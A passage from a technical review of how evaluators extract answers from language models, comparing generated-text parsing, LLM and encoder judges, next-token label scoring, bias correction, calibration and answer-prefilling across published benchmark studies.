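| Qwen-3 0.6B, trained on the same data | 94.3 | 97.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 |
| Qwen-3 14B, general model | 98.6 | 99.0 | 93.6 | 80.9 |
| JudgeLM 33B, trained as a general-purpose judge | 66.6 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 31.8 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge, 210M | 98.5 | 98.8 | 93.7 | 88.2 |

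Training for label extraction mattered more than model size. JudgeLM, which was built to grade replies in general, is over 150 times larger than the encoder but did worse than the search pattern on all four benchmarks. A general model with 14 billion parameters did well on most of them without special training.

The encoder learned from Nemotron's verdicts and then faced a test against Nemotron's verdicts, which favours it. To estimate agreement with people, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues use the formula

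A_H = (2ρ − 1) A_S + 1 − ρ

Here A_S is the method's agreement with Nemotron, and ρ is Nemotron's agreement with people, which is 0.964 on MMLU. The encoder agrees with Nemotron 98.5% of the time, which gives an estimated 95.0% agreement with people. For the pattern, 88.1% becomes 85.4%. The formula assumes that a method is no more likely to differ from Nemotron where Nemotron is wrong than where it is right, which is doubtful for a model trained to copy it. Even without this assumption, the encoder agrees with people more often than the pattern does, because its agreement must be at least 94.9% and the pattern's can be at most 91.7%, however the errors overlap.

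Using the encoder only when the pattern finds nothing takes less compute but corrects few errors. On multiple choice, it raised agreement with Nemotron from 88.8% to 90.5%, while using the encoder on every reply raised it to 97.7%. Most of the errors were in replies that the pattern had parsed, so an evaluator who inspects only the unparsed replies will miss them.

Hiding the question from the encoder lowered its agreement only from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple choice, but from 89.2% to 84.2% when the answers came from a passage. This suggests that hiding the question is a simple precaution against judges that solve the task themselves, at least where the reply and the reference contain enough to compare.

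### Missing labels and false gains

Most evaluators count a reply without a label as an error. Some exclude it, and others assign it a random option, as Nowak and colleagues describe for standard multiple-choice tests. With k options, random assignment raises the score on average by the share of replies without a label divided by k.

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The paper tested whether models still answer correctly when told to write in a clipped style without articles or prepositions. On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, Gemma-4-E4B, a small open-weight model from Google, scored 36.5% when it reasoned in full sentences and 71.9% in the clipped style. From these scores, it looks as if the clipped style doubled the model's ability.

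The parse rate, the share of replies in which the extractor found an answer, also rose, from 0.49 in full sentences to 0.88 in the clipped style. Dividing accuracy by parse rate gives the accuracy on parsed replies alone, which is about 74% in full sentences and 82% in the clipped style. This reduces the gain from 35 points to about 7, and even that is uncertain because the two styles produced readable answers to different sets of questions. Accuracy in the full-sentence condition is 36.5% if unreadable replies count as errors, about 49% if they are replaced with random options, and 74% if they are left out.

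Truncation is a likely cause of the low parse rate. The limit was 400 tokens for full sentences and 300 for the clipped style, and the answer was supposed to come on the last line. A long explanation could easily reach the limit before getting to that line.

Adeyemi and colleagues therefore report a gain from shorter output only if the parse rate for full sentences was at least 0.95. That rule also excludes apparent gains of 13.9 points for GPT-4o and 12.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same questions. Some of each gain may be real, but the scores can't show how much.

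A high parse rate isn't enough either, because it counts every label found, whether or not it matches the model's answer. Qwen3.5-9B scored 11.7% when answering these four-option questions in full sentences, well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, yet the audit gave no warning about its parse rate. Unless the audit missed a low parse rate, the extractor was probably returning wrong letters for many replies. Checking this would require reading a sample of replies by hand.

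### Strict and lenient scoring

Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the requested form, while lenient scoring accepts any reply with a clear meaning. The best argument for strict scoring is that the task often requires a particular form. A program that sorts reviews into folders by a one-word label can't use the reply "The writer enjoyed every minute", even if it describes the review accurately. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also regard following a format as an important ability. A strict rule also takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and can't supply an answer that the model didn't give.

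The argument against strict extraction is that it combines two abilities, answering correctly and following a format, into one score. A benchmark of scientific knowledge shouldn't rank a model lower for putting its answer letter in bold. Strict extraction is also unfair if the prompt didn't specify the format, or if the pattern favors the way one model family usually formats its answers.

A strict prompt, unlike strict scoring, changes what the model writes. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared an instruction to reply only with "Final answer: X" with one that allowed any text before that line. Averaged over all their models, accuracy on GSM8K was 43.1% with the answer alone and 73.6% when other text could come first. On MMLU the difference was smaller, 59.4% against 62.0%. A strict prompt is therefore a reasonable choice for simple labels, but a poor one for tasks that need several steps.

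Strict scoring with the production parser is the right measure for a deployed classifier, because a label that the parser can't read is useless there. The lenient score is better for claims about what a model knows or can do, provided the evaluator has checked the extractor or judge against human readings. The evaluator can compute both scores from the same saved replies, and the gap between them is the accuracy that the model loses through format alone.

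## Scoring the label words at the next token

Next-token scoring needs no extractor because there is no reply to misread. Errors come from the probabilities instead, since a label word can score high or low for reasons unrelated to the text being classified, such as how many synonyms it has or which word came just before it.

### The procedure

1. Choose one token to stand for each class, and write a prompt after which those tokens could plausibly come next, such as a review followed by "Sentiment:".
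2. Run the model once on the whole prompt.
3. Read the log-probability of each label word at position 0, and take its exponential to get a probability.
4. Renormalise, which means dividing each label word's probability by the sum for all the label words.
5. Choose the label word with the largest result.

The renormalised score of a label word c is

Q(c | x) = P(xₙ = c | x) / Σ P(xₙ = c′ | x), with the sum over all c′ in C

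Renormalising divides every label's probability by the same number, so it never changes which label scores highest. It is useful because it gives scores between 0 and 1, to which a user can apply a threshold, unlike a written label. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) recommends taking class scores from token probabilities when selecting articles for medical reviews, where relevant articles are rare. A user who would rather read some irrelevant articles than miss a relevant one can, for example, accept every article that scores above 0.2.

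### Probability outside the label set

Renormalised scores look the same whether the label words hold nearly all of the probability or almost none of it. Here are invented figures for one review and two prompts:

| Prompt after the review | "good" | "bad" | All other tokens | Q("good") | Q("bad") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was" | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "Is this review good or bad? Answer:" | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

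With the first prompt, 0.80 describes only the 5% of continuations that start with a label word.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, call the labels' total share the probability mass on answer choices. They also give a test for whether the missing probability could matter. If M is that mass, and c₁ and c₂ are the two highest-scoring labels, then synonyms outside the label set cannot change the answer when

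1 − M < P(c₁ | x) − P(c₂ | x)

In their example, the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the second option, that option would reach only 0.45. The second prompt in the table passes the test, since 0.05 is less than 0.57, but the first fails, since 0.95 is more than 0.03. When a prompt fails, the label words alone aren't enough to determine the answer, though the answer may still be right.

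The total probability on the answer options depends mostly on whether the prompt lists them. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on MMLU without worked examples. The options held about 0% of the probability when the prompt contained neither the question nor the options, and 67% when it listed the options alone. Adding the question raised this total by only about 3 percentage points but raised accuracy by about 12. Listing the options establishes what form an answer takes, and the question then shifts probability among the options.

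Putting more probability mass on the answer options doesn't always make a model more accurate. With lettered options and one worked example, the mass on the options came close to 100% for all six models. Two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the prompts that gave the options the least mass. For the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, mass and accuracy rose together. A low mass is therefore a good reason to distrust a score, but choosing the prompt with the highest mass can make a base model less accurate.

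### Synonyms that share the probability

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described how synonyms distort the comparison. In one of their examples, a model must choose what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". The model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which is a sensible answer but not an option. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little of the remaining probability, so "puddle" can score higher. They call this surface form competition, because different wordings of one idea compete for a fixed amount of probability.

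Their correction divides each option's probability by the probability it has without the question:

ŷ = argmax over y of P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain)

Here x_domain is a short string, such as "the answer is:", that shows what kind of answer to expect but contains no question. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.004 after the full question and "puddle" has 0.010. After the short string alone, their probabilities are 0.00005 and 0.001. The question makes "whirlpool bath" 80 times as likely and "puddle" only 10 times, so the correction picks "whirlpool bath".

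The correction helped on most of the datasets that Holtzman and colleagues tried, but it is hard to predict where it will help. On the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, which also consists of school science questions.

The correction only adjusts for the probability each option has without any question. It doesn't find the option's synonyms or add up their probabilities. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that it also penalises answers that suit many questions, because those answers have a high probability without any question. In their tests, the correction always improved accuracy when the prompt didn't list the options, but when it did, the correction generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003.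 They advise against using it with instruction-tuned models and recommend listing lettered options in the prompt instead, which makes sense because a letter such as "B" has few synonyms.

### Labels that start ahead

The prompt can also give a label an advantage. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3, when prompted with a few labelled examples, favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. On DBpedia, where all 14 classes are equally frequent, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Reordering the same four examples could raise a small GPT-3 model's accuracy on SST-2 from 54.3% to 93.4%.

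To measure the bias, they replaced the text with a content-free input, such as "N/A", and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. An unbiased model would give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each. With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each label's score by its score for the content-free input. Here it is for an invented review that scores 0.58 for "Positive":

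| | "Positive" | "Negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the review | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Score for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Ratio | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Ratio, renormalised | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The label changes from positive to negative. With two labels, the division is equivalent to moving the threshold, so the review now counts as positive only if "Positive" scores above 0.618 instead of 0.5. Moving the threshold can greatly affect accuracy. For one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy.

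"Calibrate Before Use" calls the method contextual calibration and distinguishes it from calibration in the statistical sense. The corrected 0.54 doesn't mean that reviews with this score are negative 54% of the time. The paper reports gains of up to 30 points on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### What later tests of bias correction found

Later methods keep the division and change what goes underneath it. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) sets three of them side by side:

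| Method | What each label's score is divided by |
|---|---|
| Contextual | Its score for a content-free input such as "N/A" |
| Domain-context | Its average score over random text from the same domain |
| Batch | Its average score over a batch of real inputs |

The batch method addresses a weakness of using "N/A" as a placeholder input. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of tasks that ask whether one text follows from another. If "N/A" replaces both texts, they are identical, so the model reasonably leans towards "entailment". Dividing by that score then adds a bias against entailment.

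Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, compared corrections on five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Two were ordinary language models, and three were diffusion models, which fill in masked positions over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The study looked for label collapse, in which a model gives nearly every text the same label. The choice of label words had a large effect. With "circle" and "square" as the labels, the models answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions, while "strong" and "weak" worked for all five models. On a balanced two-class test, a collapsed model scores about 50%, which looks like ordinary failure at the task.

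Guo and Yuan read the label probabilities directly and found collapse in 45 of 86 conditions. Contextual correction repaired 16 of the 45, and a version of Holtzman and colleagues' correction repaired 4. Batch correction restored a balanced mix of labels in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. In those 36 conditions, the model distinguished the texts, but a constant advantage for one label had hidden this. In the other nine, the scores carried no information about the text even after the correction.

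The batch result comes from test sets with equal numbers of each class, which favours the method. If 95% of a company's reviews are positive, that raises the average score for "positive", and dividing by that average removes some of the evidence that a review is positive. The method also needs a batch of inputs before it can classify the first one.

Word frequency seems to explain less of the bias than Zhao and colleagues' 2021 results suggested. They found a moderate correlation of 0.67 between how common a DBpedia class name was and how often GPT-3 predicted it. Guo and Yuan examined 14 cases of collapse in which one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, and the model favoured the more common word in only seven. The model's scores without labelled examples predicted the direction of collapse better, matching it in 33 of 45 cases.

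Correction can also do harm. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested contextual correction on Qwen3-8B with ordered classes, such as five grades from "very negative" to "very positive". They numbered the grades from 1 to 5, then reversed the numbering and counted how many predictions changed meaning. Contextual correction lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised the share of predictions that changed meaning by 3.3 points. Reversing the numbers also affects written answers. It changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of the answers written by ten recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

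### Labels of several tokens

How a class name splits into tokens depends on the model. Guo and Yuan found "toxic" split into "to" and "xic", so an evaluator who scores only the first token measures the probability of "to". Scoring only the first token also gives "very positive" and "very negative" the same score, because both start with "very".

Scoring the whole name means running the model over each candidate and multiplying the token probabilities, and that product favours short names. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product for a name of n tokens. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* shows that this introduces a different bias, because the later tokens of a familiar phrase are almost certain once the first has appeared. Suppose "Health" is one token with a probability of 0.05, and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities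 of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.95:

| | "Health" | "Business & Finance" |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| Geometric mean | 0.050 | 0.258 |

The two rules give different winners from the same model probabilities, and most of the score for "Business & Finance" comes from two tokens that give no information about the text. Neither rule was consistently better in Holtzman and colleagues' results on the largest GPT-3 model. Averaging over length raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the options are continuations of a passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on ARC-Easy.

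Bias correction can make the length problem much worse. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* tested Llama 3.1 8B on eight datasets with five labelled examples in the prompt. The raw product gave an average macro-F1 of 54.2. Applying contextual correction to the product reduced this to 15.4, because short names also score highly for the content-free input, and dividing by those scores pushed the predictions towards long names. Taking the geometric mean before correcting gave 63.5. This combination helped most on datasets with many long class names. On AG News, which has four simple classes, it lowered the score from 83.8 to 78.0.

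### The space before the answer

Even a single letter can correspond to either of two tokens. Many multiple-choice prompts end in "Answer:", and a space normally separates the colon from the letter. The evaluator can end the prompt with that space and score "D", or end the prompt at the colon and score the token for a space followed by "D". In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, these are tokens 35 and 423.

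*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 open-weight models and found that published work and standard evaluation software were split between them. On MMLU, scoring the token that includes the space gave higher accuracy for every model, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. That was enough to change the leader:

| Model | Space in the prompt (%) | Space in the label token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 |
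| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 |

On HellaSwag, the difference for Qwen 2.5 72B was more than 11 points. The convention also affected calibration. When the label token included the space, the average gap between Gemma 3 4B's renormalised probability and its accuracy fell from 7.4 points to 1.7.

A likely reason is that in ordinary text the space after a colon is almost always part of the next word's token, so a prompt ending in a bare space is an unusual input. An evaluator can find the right token by tokenising the prompt together with a sample answer and checking the last token. The choice made no difference to Llama 3.1 8B with numbered options, because its tokeniser separates the space from the digit either way.

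### Labels missing from the returned list

All of these methods need the probability of every label word, and an interface that returns only the 20 most likely tokens may leave some out. The risk is highest with prompts like "The film was", where the labels have only a small share of the probability. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of moral values in text, used the tokens "0" and "1" as labels and computed scores by renormalising their probabilities when they appeared in the returned list. It couldn't score DeepSeek-V3 this way because DeepSeek's official interface didn't fully support log-probabilities.

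One missing label need not be a problem, because a token outside the list can't be more probable than the last token on it. If "good" has a probability of 0.040 and the twentieth token has 0.002, then "bad" has at most 0.002. "Good" is therefore the more probable label, and its renormalised score is at least 0.040 / 0.042, or 0.95. If both labels are missing, each has a probability of at most 0.002, which isn't enough to rank them. Treating a missing label as zero is especially risky for bias correction, since the method would then divide by zero or by an arbitrary small number.

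### Sensitivity to the prompt

The word just before position 0 strongly influences what can follow it. Qian and colleagues gave a model a text unrelated to any class and compared "tree" with "insect" as labels. After "It is a", the model strongly favoured "tree", and after "It is an", it overwhelmingly favoured "insect". Both preferences come from English grammar rather than the text.

To see how much such details affect accuracy, they ran more than 30 prompts on each of seven datasets. They also applied contextual correction with three content-free inputs. The table gives averages over the datasets, and the spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts, in percentage points.

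| Content-free input | LLaMA2-13B accuracy (%) | Spread | LLaMA2-70B accuracy (%) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 56.5 | 10.2 | 53.3 | 9.0 |
| "N/A" | 58.5 | 14.9 | 56.3 | 9.5 |
| Empty string | 62.2 | 9.0 | 55.8 | 9.1 |
| Five "unknown" tokens | 60.8 | 9.5 | 54.7 | 9.5 |

A spread of 10 points is large. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, about one prompt in six falls more than 10 points below the average. The best correction on the 13B model raised the average by 5.7 points but reduced the spread by only about one point. On the 70B model, every correction raised the average and slightly increased the spread.

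The best correction is also hard to choose without labelled data. The empty string did best on the smaller model and "N/A" on the larger one. On ISEAR, the dataset of emotional experiences, the 13B model scored 36.8% without correction, 41.1% with the empty string and 27.5% with "N/A".

Correction probably leaves so much of the spread because it removes only a constant advantage for one label. A poor prompt can also make both label words such unnatural continuations that their probabilities hardly depend on the review, and division can't correct that. Qian and colleagues' remedy was to read later positions as well, where the last word of the prompt has less influence.

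Their figures may overstate the spread that a careful evaluator would see. One of the prompts for film reviews was the single word "Just", and most of the prompts didn't name the options. *Mind the Gap* varied the format of MMLU prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. Every prompt listed the options and included the space. Accuracy stayed between 61.5% and 62.2% when the letters were put in brackets or replaced with numbers, or when the order of the options changed, but putting the options before the question cut it to 44.5%.

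## When the next token and the written answer disagree

An evaluator who can see token probabilities can apply both next-token scoring and generate-and-parse to the same model and question. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two readouts return different labels. Computing it doesn't require an answer key, so it also works for opinion surveys.

### Six chat models in 2024

*My Answer is C* compared the readouts on six instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. The questions came from MMLU and from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions. The study used 414 of the OpinionQA questions, all about public issues. It presented each question with its options in ten orders and generated the models' replies with greedy decoding.

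The researchers fine-tuned a Mistral model on replies they had labelled by hand, to extract the chosen option from replies to the opinion questions. It matched the hand labels on 99% of test replies, while a search for a capital letter followed by a full stop matched 55%. Few of the mismatches on opinion questions can therefore be extraction errors.

On those questions, the mismatch rate for Llama 2 fell from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. Telling a model to start with a single letter usually reduced the mismatch. Showing it a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" worked less well for five of the six models. With that sample, the largest Llama 2 scored "C" highest on about 85% of questions, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked for a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly, so the next-token scores largely reflected the sample's influence.

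The MMLU prompts asked for a single letter and nothing else:

| Model | Mismatch rate (%) | Accuracy from text (%) | Accuracy from next token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

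The accuracies hide most of the disagreement. For Llama 2 7B, the readouts differed on more than half of the questions, but their accuracies were only 6.1 points apart. Let b be the percentage of questions that both readouts got right. Every question that only one of them got right is a mismatch, so

(41.0 − b) + (34.9 − b) ≤ 51.4

which means that b is at least 12.25. The text could therefore have been right, and the next token wrong, on anything from 6% to almost 29% of the questions. The reverse could have happened on up to almost 23%. This matters to anyone who uses the individual labels, because two readouts with similar averages can sort the same reviews quite differently.

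### The mismatch rate depends on the prompt

Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, ran a similar comparison on ten models. Their prompt for scoring letters ended with "The correct answer is". Four of the models also appear in *My Answer is C*, at least by name, and the MMLU mismatch rates are very different:

| Model | Mismatch in *My Answer is C* (%) | Mismatch in Lyu and colleagues (%) |
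|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 18.6 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3 | 23.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 15.1 or 10.2, depending on version | 60.8 |

The lower mismatch rate for Llama 2 7B probably comes from the end of the prompt, since a letter is a natural next token after "The correct answer is". The same ending didn't help Mistral, possibly because the script scored the wrong tokens for the letters, for example by leaving out the space before them. Mistral's accuracy was 36.2% when Lyu and colleagues scored letters and 53.5% when they scored the options as sequences. Whatever the cause, a mismatch rate applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and scoring script, and evaluators can't assume it will hold for another.

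Scoring the answer letters was more accurate than reading the text for five of the ten models on MMLU and for nine on Belebele, a reading comprehension test. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, it was more accurate for only two. Lyu and colleagues conclude that probability scores are a poor guide to how models perform in actual use, because people read the text. That is a good reason to measure the text, but a low agreement rate doesn't show which of the two readouts was wrong.

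### A subject that the model refused to answer

One MMLU subject, "moral scenarios", asks whether the narrators of two short stories do something clearly wrong. Lyu and colleagues reproduce a harmless example in which a driver brakes to avoid a ball and a parent teaches children to play the xylophone. *Look at the Text*, the follow-up to *My Answer is C*, reports that Llama 2 7B Chat refused all 895 questions in this subject, so its accuracy from text was zero. Next-token scoring still returned a letter for every question and gave the model a score.

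Neither number measures whether the model can judge these stories. The zero shows that it doesn't answer under this prompt, which is what matters to someone who wants to deploy it as a classifier. The next-token score should be compared with the score from guessing, which would be about 25% if the correct letters are evenly distributed. With 895 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so a score of 35% would be good evidence that the letter probabilities contain information about the stories, but 26% would not. To find out what the model can do, an evaluator needs a prompt or another elicitation method that gets it to answer.

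Refusals were also common in the opinion survey, where Llama 2 7B refused to answer about half of the questions. *My Answer is C* included "Refused" among the lettered options, so next-token scoring could have selected it, but written refusals still caused a large part of the mismatch. A model that declines in its own words starts with a token such as "I", which next-token scoring ignores because it compares only the option letters.

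The probabilities at position 0 contain a strong signal of refusal. *Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) recorded the probabilities of all possible first tokens for about 3,000 chats and classified each chat by the three others with the most similar probabilities. On three small open models, this separated refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary requests with more than 99% accuracy. With only the 20 most likely tokens, it still reached 97.4% on GPT-4o and 97.9% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The refusal examples were openly harmful requests, which are probably easier to recognise than survey questions that a model tends to avoid. Still, an evaluator who already has the probabilities could check for likely refusals before comparing the answer letters.

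Survey research still reads answers from the next-token probabilities of option letters. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) requests the 20 most likely first tokens and keeps those that are valid option letters. If no letter has a usable probability, the method assigns every option the same probability. A model that would almost certainly refuse to answer could therefore be recorded as a population split evenly among the options.

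### Typos, word order and option order

*Look at the Text* tested which readout changes less when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The researchers took MMLU questions and added typos, replaced letters, swapped words or reordered the options. They made several variants of each question and measured how much the answers varied using entropy:

H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

P(a) is the share of variants that received answer a. H is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they are split evenly between two options. For the typos and swaps, the researchers also shuffled the options five times and took the most common answer, to separate the effect of option order from that of the wording.

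| Model | Mismatch rate (%) | Typos, next token | Typos, text | Option order, next token | Option order, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The written answers were more stable than the next-token answers for the three models with high mismatch rates, and about equally stable for Mistral. Correcting the next-token scores for a preference for particular letters didn't eliminate the difference. For Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the written answers were still less biased towards particular letters than the corrected scores were.

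The readout position was part of the problem. Llama 2 always started its response with a space token, and Gemma usually started with "Answer:". When the researchers scored Llama 2's second token and Gemma's third token instead, the results became slightly more stable, but the text answers were still more stable.

Stability can be misleading when a model refuses. On the moral scenarios, Llama 2 7B's text showed no preference for any letter because it never chose one. Refusing every variant of a question also gives an entropy of zero, so some of the text's advantage for Llama 2 7B may reflect consistent refusals. Refusals don't explain the text's advantage for Gemma 7B, which rarely answered outside the options. Gemma 7B's text was also much more accurate than its next token, at 50.8% compared with 30.2%.

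### The same weights at 77.2% and 21.1%

These models are old, but the disagreement has continued with newer ones. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

| Readout | Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generate-and-parse | Chat template, no worked examples | 77.2 |
| Generate-and-parse | Chat template, five worked examples | 75.2 |
| Scoring the options by probability | Plain text, five worked examples | 75.8 |
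| Scoring the letters at position 0 | Chat template | 21.1 |

The last result is slightly below chance. Probability scoring can work on this model, since it reached 75.8% with a plain-text prompt. It failed when the evaluator looked for the letter at the first position after a chat template, where the model didn't reliably put it.

Llama-3.1-8B's results on SciQ showed that a missing letter at position 0 doesn't always ruin the ranking. Verma did not establish why Qwen3 behaved so differently. If its reasoning mode was on, position 0 would normally have held the start of the reasoning.

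The gap between generating an answer and scoring letters after a chat template was 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other. A fair comparison also has to keep the worked examples in the same order, because Verma found that reordering the same five examples moved Qwen3-8B's MMLU accuracy between 35.8% and 69.8%.

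Either method can give the higher score, depending on the model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) tested two recent open models on RedSage-Bench, a set of cybersecurity questions. Gemma 4 scored 86.6% by token probabilities and 45.7% by generated text, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. Gemma 4 therefore leads by 27 points when scored by token probabilities but trails by 40 when scored by generated text. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 because their interfaces didn't provide the necessary probabilities.

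A model is very unlikely to score 86% on multiple-choice questions by chance. Unless the extractor supplied the answers or the questions had leaked into the training data, both models could answer most of this test. Yet each scored much lower with one of the readouts. A high score from either readout is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can answer the questions than a low score is that it can't.

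### Prefilling the start of the reply

Cappelletti and colleagues name two ways the first token can fail. In first-token misalignment, the most likely token isn't one of the options. In first-token misinterpretation, the token matches an option letter but serves another purpose, such as "A" used as an article.

They fix this by prefilling the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" followed by a space, and then scoring the letters at the next token.

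Two measurements show whether the repair has worked. The first-token validity rate is the percentage of questions on which the most likely token in the whole vocabulary is a valid option. It detects misalignment. Continuation diversity is meant to detect misinterpretation, and is defined as

CD = S / FTVR

where S is the number of different tokens that follow a valid first token, and FTVR is the validity rate. If "B" is an answer, the next token is usually a full stop or the end of the reply. If "A" is an article, almost any noun or adjective can follow, so S is larger.

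For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the prefix raised the validity rate from 9.5% to 99.3% and lowered continuation diversity from 4.38 to 0.05. Continuation diversity is harder to interpret than the validity rate because it divides a count by a percentage, so it rises when fewer first tokens are valid, even if the continuations are no more varied. One pair of values in the paper, a diversity of 0.11 at a validity rate of 3.5%, would imply less than one distinct token. The measure is probably best used only to check whether a change in the prompt made the continuations more or less uniform. Reading a few dozen continuations would be more informative.

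The same model's MMLU accuracy depends heavily on how the evaluator uses the first token:

| Readout for Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|
| The most likely token in the whole vocabulary must be the correct letter | 6.4 |
| The highest-scoring letter must be correct | 63.1 |
| The same, with an instruction to answer only with an option | 63.7 |
| The same, with the prefix instead of the instruction | 68.4 |

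The 6.4% score is low almost entirely because of format. Only 9.5% of the top tokens were letters, and about two thirds of those were correct. Comparing only the letters recovers most of the score, and the prefix adds another 5.3 points.

That last difference is somewhat uncertain. With the prefix, the most likely token was the correct letter on 64.0% of questions, while the highest-scoring letter was correct on 68.4%. These figures should be within 0.7 points of each other, because the most likely token was a letter on 99.3% of questions, and whenever it is a letter, it is also the highest-scoring one. They are 4.4 points apart, so the two measurements must have differed in some detail, perhaps in which tokens counted as letters or which questions they used.

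Across 14 benchmarks, the prefix's average gain over plain next-token scoring ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. Without the prefix, Gemma-2-9B started its replies with "The", so its validity rate was 0% on all four benchmarks where Cappelletti and colleagues measured it. The prefix raised its MMLU accuracy from 33.9% to 72.1%, but the instruction alone raised it to 70.2%, so most of this gain didn't require prefilling. Instructions were less reliable elsewhere. On ARC-Easy, the instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 90.2% to 78.7%, while the prefix raised it to 94.7%.

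### Calibration with a prefix

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Cappelletti and colleagues measured this with adaptive calibration error. For each option, the method sorts the predicted probabilities, divides them into groups of equal size, and compares the average probability in each group with how often that option was correct. The error is the average difference, so lower is better.

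| Model | MMLU, no prefix | MMLU, prefix | OpenBookQA, no prefix | OpenBookQA, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.206 | 0.129 | 0.444 | 0.252 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.246 | 0.213 | 0.327 | 0.289 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.173 | 0.164 | 0.288 | 0.252 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.340 | 0.272 |

The error fell for all four models on all four benchmarks tested. Log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, also fell in all 16 cases. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, got slightly worse in two. Even with the prefix, an error of 0.252 is large, so users should be careful about setting a threshold on these probabilities without checking them against labelled data.

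The model's confidence also needs a definition. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) distinguishes the raw probability of a letter from its renormalised score. The two are almost equal when a prefix puts nearly all of the probability on letters. Neither measures how confident the model would be in an answer it reached after writing out its reasoning.

### Where the prefix lowered accuracy

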